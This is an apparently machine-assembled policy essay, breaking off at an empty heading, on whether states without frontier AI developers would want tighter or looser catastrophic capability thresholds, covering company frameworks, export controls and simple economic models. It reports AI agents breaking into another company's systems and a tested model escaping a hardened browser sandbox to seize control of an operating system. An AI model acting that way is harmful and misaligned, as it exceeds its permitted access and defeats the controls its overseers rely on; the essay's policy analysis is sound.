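# Would Wider International Participation Tighten or Loosen Catastrophic AI Thresholds?

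## What catastrophic AI thresholds are, who sets them and what tightening means

Developers of advanced AI test their models for abilities that could help cause harm on a very large scale, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. A capability threshold is a stated level of such an ability at which the developer must add safeguards, restrict access or stop work on the model. The leading companies began writing thresholds into their own safety policies in 2023, and governments have since tied a few laws and voluntary agreements to them. A red line, by contrast, prohibits a system, an ability or a use whatever the safeguards.

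Nearly everyone who has set catastrophic AI thresholds works for one of a handful of companies or for a government that hosts one. Most states host no such company. Anyone estimating whether the thresholds would tighten or loosen if those states had a real say has to settle first what the thresholds are, who sets them and what tightening means, because people who skip these questions often disagree without noticing that they are estimating different things.

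### How a threshold works

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy for judging its own models, gives a rough sense of what "catastrophic" means. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's capacity to speed up AI research). Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

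A model meets the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. It also meets that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when a user gives it only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development, but only until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would be good enough.

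On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was preparing for release. By 1 September it was sure that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that expert testers saw the model break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying machine, and go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

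Two days later the company released it as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists safeguards added before the release, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and an alignment test that blocks internal use if the model fails. The public version lacks some features. It will review code for security holes, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reported, but it will not write a proof-of-concept exploit. OpenAI at first limited the advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later.

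The most severe level in the framework led to some weeks of delay and a restricted product. It is hard to tell how much of the delay the threshold itself caused, because OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Halt" was conditional from the start, and OpenAI both wrote the condition and decided when it had met it.

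The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a red line on much the same ability. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes the rule that no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. Whether laboratory exploits prove that ability is debatable, but if they do, the rule prohibits Astra, however closely it is monitored.

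A limit's label does not reliably show whether it is a red line or a threshold. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as specific, non-negotiable prohibitions. Yet its examples include a ministerial statement from the 2024 Seoul summit on risk levels that developers must not pass "without effective mitigation", which is a threshold by the post's own definition. The quickest way to tell the two apart is to look for an "unless" or a "without", because a limit is a threshold if enough safeguards can make the conduct acceptable.

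### Who draws the lines now

AI companies mostly set the thresholds themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI may also consider the views of outsiders, including academics, independent experts, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and "the U.S. government and its partners". It also acknowledges ideas from the corresponding documents at Anthropic and Meta. Partner governments can only offer their opinions, and other foreign governments have no evident way to contribute.

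A company can also change its thresholds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework as Astra neared the Critical level. A company also doesn't need a threshold to hold back a model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

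The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the nearest thing to a common international rule for companies. They came out of the same Seoul summit, and 20 technology organisations have signed them. Each signatory promises to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. They mention outside input from "trusted actors", including the company's home government as appropriate, but a state with no frontier developer cannot contribute as a home government.

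European law has more force, but it sets no level of ability at which training must stop. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. This threshold uses computing effort as a proxy for dangerous ability, and the Act's accompanying code of practice leaves developers to define their own risk tiers. The Act does draw red lines around some uses of AI, such as social scoring and subliminal manipulation, but these uses are far from catastrophic.

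In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's law lets these developers choose their own thresholds but requires them to describe the ones they use.

The United States has its own threshold, but it is secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order disclaims any power to license models or clear them in advance. A review framework followed in August. Under it, developers may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and open-weight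 models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, appear to be exempt (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). On 9 September, a coalition of American groups was still asking the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Diplomats from countries such as Norway or Malawi had little hope of influencing a threshold that American civil society could not read.

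On 29 September, President Trump signed a White House accord with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single method of testing. It is voluntary, and no other government or company has signed it.

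The EU is the one real exception to this pattern. Estonia and Portugal host no frontier developer, but both had a vote on the AI Act in the Council, where member governments sit. Norway, which is outside the EU, did not have a vote.

### Which states are missing, and what a say would mean

The category that matters for thresholds is the non-developer state, one that hosts no company or laboratory training the most capable general models. Writers on AI governance often call the states that lack a voice "the Global South" or "developing countries", but neither term matches this category. Norway is rich and Malawi is poor, yet both are non-developer states. China counts itself a developing country at the UN but is not one of them, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot train models there that Nolan describes as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. India is a developing country that trains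 its own models, but none of them ranks with the leaders, so strictly it is a non-developer state for now. An estimator who treats India as a typical non-developer state will probably misjudge it, because a government that hopes to host a frontier developer has reason to consider how limits might later apply to it.

It is a mistake to treat a statement by "developing countries" as evidence about non-developer states, or the reverse. If the countries covered include China, which is a developer, or leave out Norway, which is not, the evidence is about a group other than non-developer states.

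"Participation" can also mean several things. The weakest form is consultation, because whoever drafts a threshold can ignore the results. In December 2025, for example, the non-profit The Future Society held a session called *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, where 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from governments, UNESCO and AI companies, discussed which risks nobody should permit. The participants spoke on condition that their remarks not be attributed, so the record doesn't show what the people from each government wanted.

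A state that signs an agreed text has somewhat more influence, because it can refuse to sign if it dislikes the wording. How much that matters depends on how much the drafters want its signature. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement. Their signatures show that they could accept the wording, but are weak evidence of what they would have written themselves.

A vote lets a government change a threshold against the wishes of those who drafted it. A veto, which each participant holds when a text needs everyone's consent, is stronger still. Any estimate should therefore first state which of these powers the non-developer states would have. Otherwise, someone who forecasts that "wider participation" will loosen thresholds can defend the forecast after almost any outcome by saying they meant a different kind of participation.

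### Stringency has five parts

A limit is stringent to the extent that it restrains, and it can do so in several ways that move independently.

The trigger level is how dangerous a model must be before anything happens; a lower trigger is stricter. Readers judge trigger levels badly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 policy, said the Critical cyber threshold "sounds extremely high", but Astra crossed it within seventeen months. Scope is which dangers and activities the limit covers, for instance whether it applies to a company's own use of an unreleased model or only to sales. The required response ranges from writing a report to stopping work. Binding force is what happens to a developer who ignores the limit, and under most of the texts above the only consequence is embarrassment. The last element is the share of developers covered. For example,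 a rule that applies only to six American companies does not cover DeepSeek.

OpenAI's revision of April 2025 shows that the parts of a threshold can change in different directions within a single document. The revision narrowed the framework's scope. OpenAI said it would now handle persuasion, the danger that a model might manipulate people on a large scale, outside the framework. It also moved autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided, to a list of research topics that have no thresholds. But self-improvement got thresholds of its own. Under one fairly concrete Critical test, development halts if a model brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. This makes the trigger tighter, at least in the sense that a company would find it harder to dispute a number than a phrase. On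 binding force, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The framework became looser on election manipulation and arguably tighter on runaway AI research, though the clause about rivals weakens the second claim. The sensible procedure is to mark each part separately as tighter, looser or unchanged, and then to say which parts matter most for the catastrophe under discussion. Adding up the marks does not work, because four small tightenings in a non-binding text may restrain less than one clause enforced by a fine.

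### Limits A and B

The following example uses two hypothetical limits for a model that tests show can attack a defended network without human help. This ability is close to OpenAI's Critical level.

Under Limit A, the developer may not train such a model further or use it internally until outsiders have cleared its safeguards. This is a development-side limit because it restrains the people who build the model. Under Limit B, nobody may publish the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model), and anyone outside the developer's home country needs a licence to use it. This is a diffusion-side limit because it restricts who may obtain the technology.

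| Part of stringency | Limit A | Limit B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger level | Can attack a defended network unaided | The same |
| Scope | Further training and internal use | Publication of weights and foreign use |
| Required response | Stop until outsiders clear the safeguards | Keep the weights private; obtain a licence for each foreign user |
| Binding force | Open | Open |
| Share of developers covered | Open | Open |

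The last two rows are deliberately left open because they depend on the agreement that adopts a limit, not on the limit's wording. Negotiators can concede a great deal on these two points without changing that wording.

With Astra, OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient and went ahead. The main change under Limit A is that it would have had to pause training until somebody else had judged them. Limit B would have affected access more than the weights, which OpenAI did not publish anyway. OpenAI chose who could use the advanced cyber features, but under B a licensing authority would decide whether a bank in Oslo or a ministry in Lilongwe could use the model at all.

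Suppose negotiators amend A by lowering the trigger to cover models that merely give a trained attacker substantial help, and in exchange let the developer's own safety team decide whether to clear a model. The new version covers more models, and covers them sooner, but it removes clearance by outsiders, the only feature that distinguishes A from what OpenAI already does. For a model as capable as Astra, the amendment is a loosening, even though it could be announced as a tightening, because the old trigger would also have covered that model and outsiders would have had to clear it.

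### Counting risks instead of duties

Listing more dangers does not make a text stricter, though assuming that it does is by far the most common error in comparing texts. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign backed at its launch in September 2025 by more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations, lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations, among other dangers. OpenAI's framework tracks only three categories. But the Global Call places no obligations on developers. It asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and sets none itself, which is reasonable for a campaign but means it should not be scored as a strict limit.

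The Future Society's session covered seven domains, and its organisers state that the resulting proposals do not represent full consensus. Some proposals are specific, such as a ban on models that update their own weights in real time, but the recommended thresholds for slowing or stopping development are "yet to be defined".

The error is easy to catch by checking whether a text specifies a test result, the developer it applies to, what that developer must then do, and the consequence of not doing it. Limit A specifies the first three but leaves the consequence open. OpenAI's Critical level also specifies the first three, but only the company's reputation backs them. The Global Call specifies none of the four.

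A second check is whether removing the list of dangers would remove any duty. The White House accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, has companies monitor their models in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". Without those words, the internal team, the auditor and the board committee would still have the same work to do. Adding nuclear weapons and mass manipulation would make the accord look broader, but it still wouldn't set a level of ability at which any of the six companies had to stop.

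## Estimating what a state without frontier developers gains and loses

When a company in California trains a model that can break into defended networks, people in Norway and Malawi bear part of the risk without having had a say in the decision. Economists call harm that one party imposes on others a negative externality. A factory will burn more coal if it does not have to pay for the damage its smoke does to the next town, and a developer will accept more risk if it does not have to pay for harm to people abroad. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so an American government that counted only American lives would leave out about 96% of the deaths when it weighed a risk of extinction.

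The asymmetric-exposure argument builds on this. A state that bears the risk of frontier AI but receives fewer of the benefits should want development to stop, or at least pause for safeguards, at a lower level of ability than the developer's home state would choose. In September 2026, many ministers at the UN asked who benefits from AI and who bears its risks, The Straits Times reported in *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. In *AI and the Global South*, a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, Danish (2026) warns that most of these countries could miss the benefits of AI and still suffer disproportionately from its adverse effects. The paper is mainly about jobs, industry and digital access, so it supports the claim about benefits much better than any claim about catastrophe.

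### The preferred ceiling

A small model makes the argument easier to test. Let x be the highest level of ability that AI models may reach anywhere, on an arbitrary scale, and suppose that a state values that level at

b·10x − h·x²

Here b is how much the state gains from each step up in ability and h is how exposed it is to harm, both relative to a developer state, for which each equals 1. The squared term makes each step more dangerous than the one before. Another step is worth taking as long as the extra benefit, 10b, exceeds the extra harm, 2hx. The state's preferred ceiling is therefore x = 5b/h, and a lower ceiling means a stricter trigger level.

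To bring in Limit A, suppose that the outsiders who must clear a model's safeguards never clear one above 3.

| State | b | h | Preferred ceiling | Value if models reach 5 | Value if Limit A holds them at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer state | 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 21 |
| Non-developer state | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | −10 | 1.2 |
| The same state, if its poor population values each gain three times as much | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5 | 30 | 25.2 |

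Left to itself, the developer state goes to 5 and the non-developer state ends up worse off than if AI had never existed. Limit A costs the developer state 4 points and saves the other state more than 11. But if the non-developer state is poor enough to value each gain three times as much, it prefers the same ceiling as the developer, and Limit A costs it nearly 5 points. (Limit B, which restricts publication and foreign use, mostly lowers a foreign state's b and leaves x alone, so the table does not apply to it.)

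The preferred ceiling depends only on the ratio of b to h. If both double, the ceiling stays the same, but the state has twice as much at stake. The model therefore shows which way a state would want to move a threshold, but not how hard its diplomats would push. The numbers are also invented, so the 1.7 is only an illustration, and a real estimate would need evidence on each input.

### What the state gains

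Current AI use is a natural starting point for estimating b. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each period. Microsoft bases these estimates on data its own products send back, adjusted for internet access and its share of the device market.

| Place | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
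|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Norway | 45.3% | 48.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% |
| Malawi | 8.9% | 10.9% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 27.5% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 15.4% |

Norway is a problem for the simple version of the argument because a much larger share of Norwegians than Americans use AI. Norway misses out on the developers' profits and the taxes on them, but those are only part of what Americans gain. A non-developer state can therefore have a high b, and 0.4 is probably far too low for Norway.

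The figures for poor countries are less reliable. Malawi, Mozambique, Madagascar and Angola have identical values in every period, and so do twelve West African countries from Benin to Togo, so these are probably regional estimates rather than separate ones for each country. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives a far lower figure for ChatGPT alone, which 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries had adopted in April 2025, against nearly 25% in high-income countries. Only 23% of people in low-income countries are online, according to UN figures that Danish cites, so roughly one person in 600 there used ChatGPT. Microsoft's figure for Malawi in the same half-year is 8.9%. Use of other products may explain some of the difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Use is low on either measure, but how low is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

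Use is also a poor measure of gain, since a farmer who checks a weather forecast once counts the same as a programmer who uses AI all day. Growth estimates are a better measure. In the most optimistic scenario the World Bank reports, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in emerging and developing ones. The second group gains a third as many percentage points, which would put b at about 0.33.

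The Bank is much more hopeful about what could happen. Its press release *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) claims that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, against 18.7% in high-income countries. On that measure, b would be 0.87. But the Bank says this depends on governments acting quickly to close gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and institutional quality. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity. Of the 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by the middle of 2026.

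International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists estimated in an article carried by IPS (2026) that AI would add just 0.2% to sub-Saharan Africa's GDP over the next decade at current levels of preparedness. The article is based on research by Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), *Unlocking the Potential*. Goko, reporting on the research for Reuters, put the gain at about 4% if electricity supply, internet access and digital skills improve. The larger gain also requires AI to spread beyond the firms that are already digitally connected, according to ITWeb Africa's *IMF sees 4% AI growth boost for Africa*. It is about twenty times the smaller one and depends on improvements in infrastructure and skills, which no AI threshold affects.

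If b is between 0.33 and 0.87 and h stays at 1.2, the preferred ceiling is between 1.4 and 3.6. That whole range is below the developer state's preferred ceiling of 5, so the dispute about benefits does not by itself overturn the argument.

There is also reason to doubt the model's assumption that benefits keep rising in a straight line. The Bank's chief economist told developing countries that they "do not need large models or big data centers" and should adapt small, low-cost tools. Most of the Bank's examples, such as a weather forecasting system for farmers in the Indian state of Telangana, have little to do with frontier models. If a state gets everything it can use by the time x reaches 2, its preferred ceiling can't be higher than 2, however large the total benefit. An estimator should therefore ask what the next frontier model would add, rather than what AI as a whole is worth to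 Africa. This distinction matters less over long periods, because today's cheap tools derive from earlier frontier models and a ceiling would eventually hold back cheap tools too.

### What the state stands to lose

A Malawian is exactly as exposed to extinction as an American, so h is 1 for both countries and any difference in their preferred ceilings has to come from b. With b at 0.4, the ceiling is then 2 instead of 1.7. The argument still holds, because it only requires poor countries to gain less, not to be more exposed.

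Smaller catastrophes would hit some countries harder than others, and engineered disease is the clearest case. Limited internet access would not protect Malawi from a pathogen, and a country with few doctors and laboratories is likely to notice an outbreak late and lose more of the people who fall ill. Rich countries would probably get vaccines first, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic. An h above 1 seems right here, though 1.2 is only a guess.

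For cyberattacks the direction is less certain. The World Bank warns that attackers can use AI against countries with old computer systems and too little capacity to detect harmful incidents. But a country where most people are offline has fewer banks, hospitals and power stations that an attacker can reach through a network. Norway has better defences than Malawi but many more networked services to protect. Malawi's h for cyberattacks could plausibly be below 1 today, and it will change as the country puts more services online, perhaps faster than it learns to protect them.

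Exposure differs so much by danger that h needs a separate estimate for each threshold. For example, Limit A concerns attacks on networks, so anyone who cites a shortage of hospital beds to justify a high h for it is reusing an estimate from a different threshold.

Job losses should not count towards h, even though a government may well worry about them more than about catastrophe. The World Bank reports that AI has already cut monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20% for the most exposed white-collar occupations. But Limit A would not bring back call-centre jobs, because the chatbots that answer phones are far below its trigger.

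### How much risk a population should accept

The third row of the first table, in which a poor population values each gain three times as much, has some economic theory behind it. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should go on using an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. After T years consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). It is worth continuing as long as

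δ · v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for people who consume c. The left side is the expected loss from one more year of use and the right side is the gain. For Americans, Jones takes a year of life to be worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption to be about $40,000, so v is roughly 6.

Jones sets g at 10% a year, around five times the historical American rate, and tries two values for the risk δ, which he admits are made up. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5. Americans already value life more highly than that, with a v of 6, so they should not use the AI at all. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, so they should use it until v rises to 10.

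How long that takes depends on how fast extra income loses its value, which Jones represents with γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's income improves their wellbeing by the same amount whether they start rich or poor. The value of life then rises slowly with income, and society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, at a total extinction risk of 33%. When γ is 2, extra income loses its value much faster, so more money soon adds little to people's wellbeing compared with what they would lose by dying. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. When γ is 3, the acceptable risk is about 2%.

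Longer lives change the result more than higher incomes do. In a second version of the model, where the danger is a one-time risk at adoption, a society with γ = 2 should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. If the AI also halves the death rate, the society should accept up to 29%. This could matter a lot in countries with few doctors. But according to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, so nobody can predict such gains with much confidence.

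Jones points out that people in the poorest countries should be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards, because extra consumption is worth more to them. He does not work out an example for a poor country, but his formula can be applied to one. He puts American living standards at about 50 times those of the least developed countries. With γ = 1, v for a population at one-fiftieth of American consumption is about 2.1, roughly a third of the American value. Each gain in income therefore counts nearly three times as much against the risk of death, which gives the third row's multiplier. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction, Americans should refuse it and this population should use it for 29 years, accepting a 44% chance of extinction.

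With γ = 2, the formula gives the same population a negative value of life, as if its members would be better off dead. This is absurd, so the formula fails well before consumption falls to the level of the poorest countries. At half of American consumption, it still gives usable answers, which again favor accepting more risk: about five years of use and a 10% risk, where Americans should accept none.

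These figures assume that AI makes the poor country grow by 10% a year, but the World Bank and the IMF expect a much smaller effect. The next table applies Jones's formula to their estimates, with γ at 1, to calculate the highest yearly extinction risk each population should accept.

| Population and estimate | Extra growth per year | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable yearly risk |
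|---|---|---|---|
| American consumption, World Bank's best case for advanced economies | 2.4 points | 6 | 0.40% |
| One-fiftieth of that, World Bank's best case for emerging and developing economies | 0.8 points | 2.1 | 0.38% |
| One-fiftieth, IMF with reforms | about 0.4 points | 2.1 | 0.19% |
| One-fiftieth, IMF at current preparedness | 0.02 points | 2.1 | 0.01% |

In the first two rows, the poor population gains a third as much as the Americans but values each gain three times as much, so it should accept about the same risk. But the World Bank's second group includes countries such as Brazil and China, which are much more than one-fiftieth as rich as America. The IMF rows fit the poorest countries better, at least in Africa, and in those rows the acceptable risk is between a fortieth and a half of the American figure. Poverty makes people more willing to take risks for a given gain,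 but the gains now forecast for poor countries are too small for this to make them accept more risk than Americans.

The formula implies that rich states without frontier developers should accept about as much risk as the United States for the same growth. Norwegians, for example, consume at roughly the American level, so they should value life about as highly. If Norway wants stricter thresholds than the United States does, the reason is probably something outside the model, such as a public that gives more weight to foreign lives.

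The multiplier of three applies only when income is compared with lives, which bears directly on Limit A. If a cyberattack destroys money and kills nobody, the loss also matters three times as much to a poor population. In the preferred-ceiling model, b and h would then both triple, and the ceiling would fall back to 1.7. If half the harm is money and half is lives, the ceiling is 2.5. Poverty can therefore reverse the argument for a threshold on engineered pandemics without reversing the argument for one on cyberattacks. An estimate that applies the multiplier to gains but not to financial losses is mistaken.

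Jones also leaves out the option of waiting, though he notes that it may be best to delay an AI until it is safer. Limit A is a delay of that kind. A population that would take the gamble if the only alternative were giving up AI for good might still support Limit A, provided the review reduced the risk and did not take too long.

### Governments negotiate, populations do not

Everything so far describes what would be good for a population. Jones imagines a planner who weighs everyone's welfare equally, but diplomats negotiate for governments, which do not.

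The gains may go to people whom ministers hear from. In Kenya, an AI business adviser improved results for small firms that were already doing well and worsened them for struggling ones. The World Bank finds more generally that productivity gains in low- and middle-income countries go disproportionately to a select group of firms. A government that listens mostly to such firms will act as though b were higher than it is for the average citizen. Some of these firms' owners are rich by any standard, so the poverty multiplier doesn't apply to their gains. Governments also use AI themselves. Kenya's judiciary uses it to help assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, and ministries may value it for tax collection or surveillance. As for the harm, a minister who expects to leave office in three years has less reason to worry about a catastrophe ten years away.

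A government may also adopt a position that its population's interests don't support. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could have real influence on the governance of catastrophic AI risk. They also consider what would happen if such countries came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial for their development, and compare this to climate negotiations, where developing countries argued that a low-carbon transition would hinder growth. A government that held this view of AI would negotiate as if b were high, even if the IMF's 0.2% turned out to be right.

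Most of this pushes towards looser thresholds, but how strongly is unknown. It is safer to estimate b separately for the population and for the people who instruct the delegation. If the two resulting ceilings fall on opposite sides of the developer state's ceiling, the economic estimates cannot show whether the government will favour a tighter or looser threshold, and its statements and votes should be given more weight.

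### When the argument holds and when it reverses

A state should want stricter lines than the developer's home state whenever its b is smaller than its h. On present evidence, this is true of Malawi. AI adds little to its growth, most of the AI it could use is much less capable than frontier models, and losses from a network attack would hurt a poor country badly, even if it has fewer networks to attack. If Malawi's government weighed these things as its people would, it should support Limit A and ask for a lower trigger.

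The argument reverses if frontier models bring poor countries fast growth or longer lives while the main danger is to life, because a poor population then has good reason to accept more risk than a rich one. It can reverse before then if the officials and firms that shape a government's position expect to gain much more than everyone else, or if the country hopes to host a frontier developer. That hope is why India's b may be higher than an estimate based on its 17.6% usage.

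The argument was always weak for Norway. If Norwegians get nine-tenths of the American benefit and face the same harm, their preferred ceiling is 4.5, which is too close to 5 to show how Norway would vote on Limit A.

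## Separating limits on building models from limits on access to them

A state's preferred ceiling doesn't indicate how it would vote on Limit B, which lets the developer build the model but restricts who else may have it. A government can want a strict limit on training and no limit on access, so whether these states want stricter limits depends on which limit is meant.

The model from the last section shows how much the two answers can differ. Suppose that B halves the benefits from AI for the same non-developer state, which had b at 0.4 and h at 1.2.

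| | Without Limit B | With Limit B |
|---|---|---|
| Models reach 5 | −10 | −20 |
| Limit A holds models at 3 | 1.2 | −4.8 |

The state gains from A and loses from B, whether or not the other is in place. B might also make the state safer, but if A is already in place, B would have to cut h by more than half to be worth adding. These numbers are still invented. More generally, a foreign user is certain to lose something under B, while B's effect on that user's safety depends on things B may not control.

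### Sorting real limits

Most proposals for stopping dangerous development limit the building of models rather than access to them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would prevent training runs above a set amount of computing anywhere in the world. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would cap training and also restrict research on better algorithms. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is also a limit on building, since it halts development if a model speeds up AI research enough.

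Limits on access to AI technology are more common in existing law than limits on building models, and they resemble the controls that supplier states place on nuclear technology. The American controls on AI chips are the most developed. Before November 2026, exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries required licences, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule that took effect on 19 November added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and requires licences for the United Arab Emirates except in deals between pre-approved entities.

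The rule also sets a threshold, requiring a licence for chips going to a data centre, in any country, that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would perform about 10^25 operations in a year, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. They could train Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open-weight models of January 2026, in about seven months, based on the research institute Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute. So the American threshold is roughly as low as the European one, but it depends on the customer's nationality, and crossing it leads to a licence application instead of a safety assessment.

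Limit B's licence for foreign users also has a precedent. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The department claimed that remote access to a model is an export, a position that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later the US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again, and it lifted the order a few days after that.

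B's ban on publishing weights has no American equivalent. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of some advanced models, but it exempted published weights because, according to *The open weight paradox*, officials judged that their benefits outweighed their risks. The November rule repealed those controls.

China came closer in October 2026, when it proposed to license exports of the weights and other core technology of any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in a global top ten (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that China would also ban the export of some AI tools for generating malicious code. But the draft exempts services that foreigners use remotely and includes plans for automatic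 licences for open-sourcing, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. China would therefore regulate exports of weights but not remote use, whereas the June order mainly affected remote use.

### Who pays, and who should object

The next table gives the position each kind of state is likely to take if it follows its material interests. These predictions need to be checked against what governments say and how they vote.

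| Limit | Side | Who pays | State with no AI industry | State building national models (India, Brazil, UAE) | Frontier state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit A: outside clearance before further training or internal use | Development | Frontier developers, through delay | For | For, while its own models are far below the trigger | Against, unless its rivals accept it too |
| Cap on training compute | Development | Frontier developers now, latecomers later | For | Wants an exemption or a rising cap | Against, unless it preserves a lead |
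| Halt on automated AI research | Development | Frontier developers | For | For, with less conviction as its own laboratories improve | Against, unless it can verify that rivals stop |
| Chip export controls | Diffusion | Buyers in the listed countries; chip makers, through lost sales | Against, but with little at stake | Strongly against | For, if it makes the chips; against, if it is the target |
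| Limit B, ban on publishing weights | Diffusion | Anyone who runs or adapts free models | Against | Strongly against | Divided |
| Limit B, licences for foreign users | Diffusion | Foreign users; developers, through lost sales | Against | Against | For, when it fears what rivals would do with the model |

Norway belongs with the states that have no AI industry of their own, but it would oppose the licences more strongly than Malawi would because far more of its people use AI.

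States that build national models object most to a ban on open weights because many of them build on another developer's open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral. Indian companies use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that China's draft controls make the future supply of these models uncertain. India therefore has reason to oppose limits on access to models, whichever government imposes them.

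### Limits that belong on both sides

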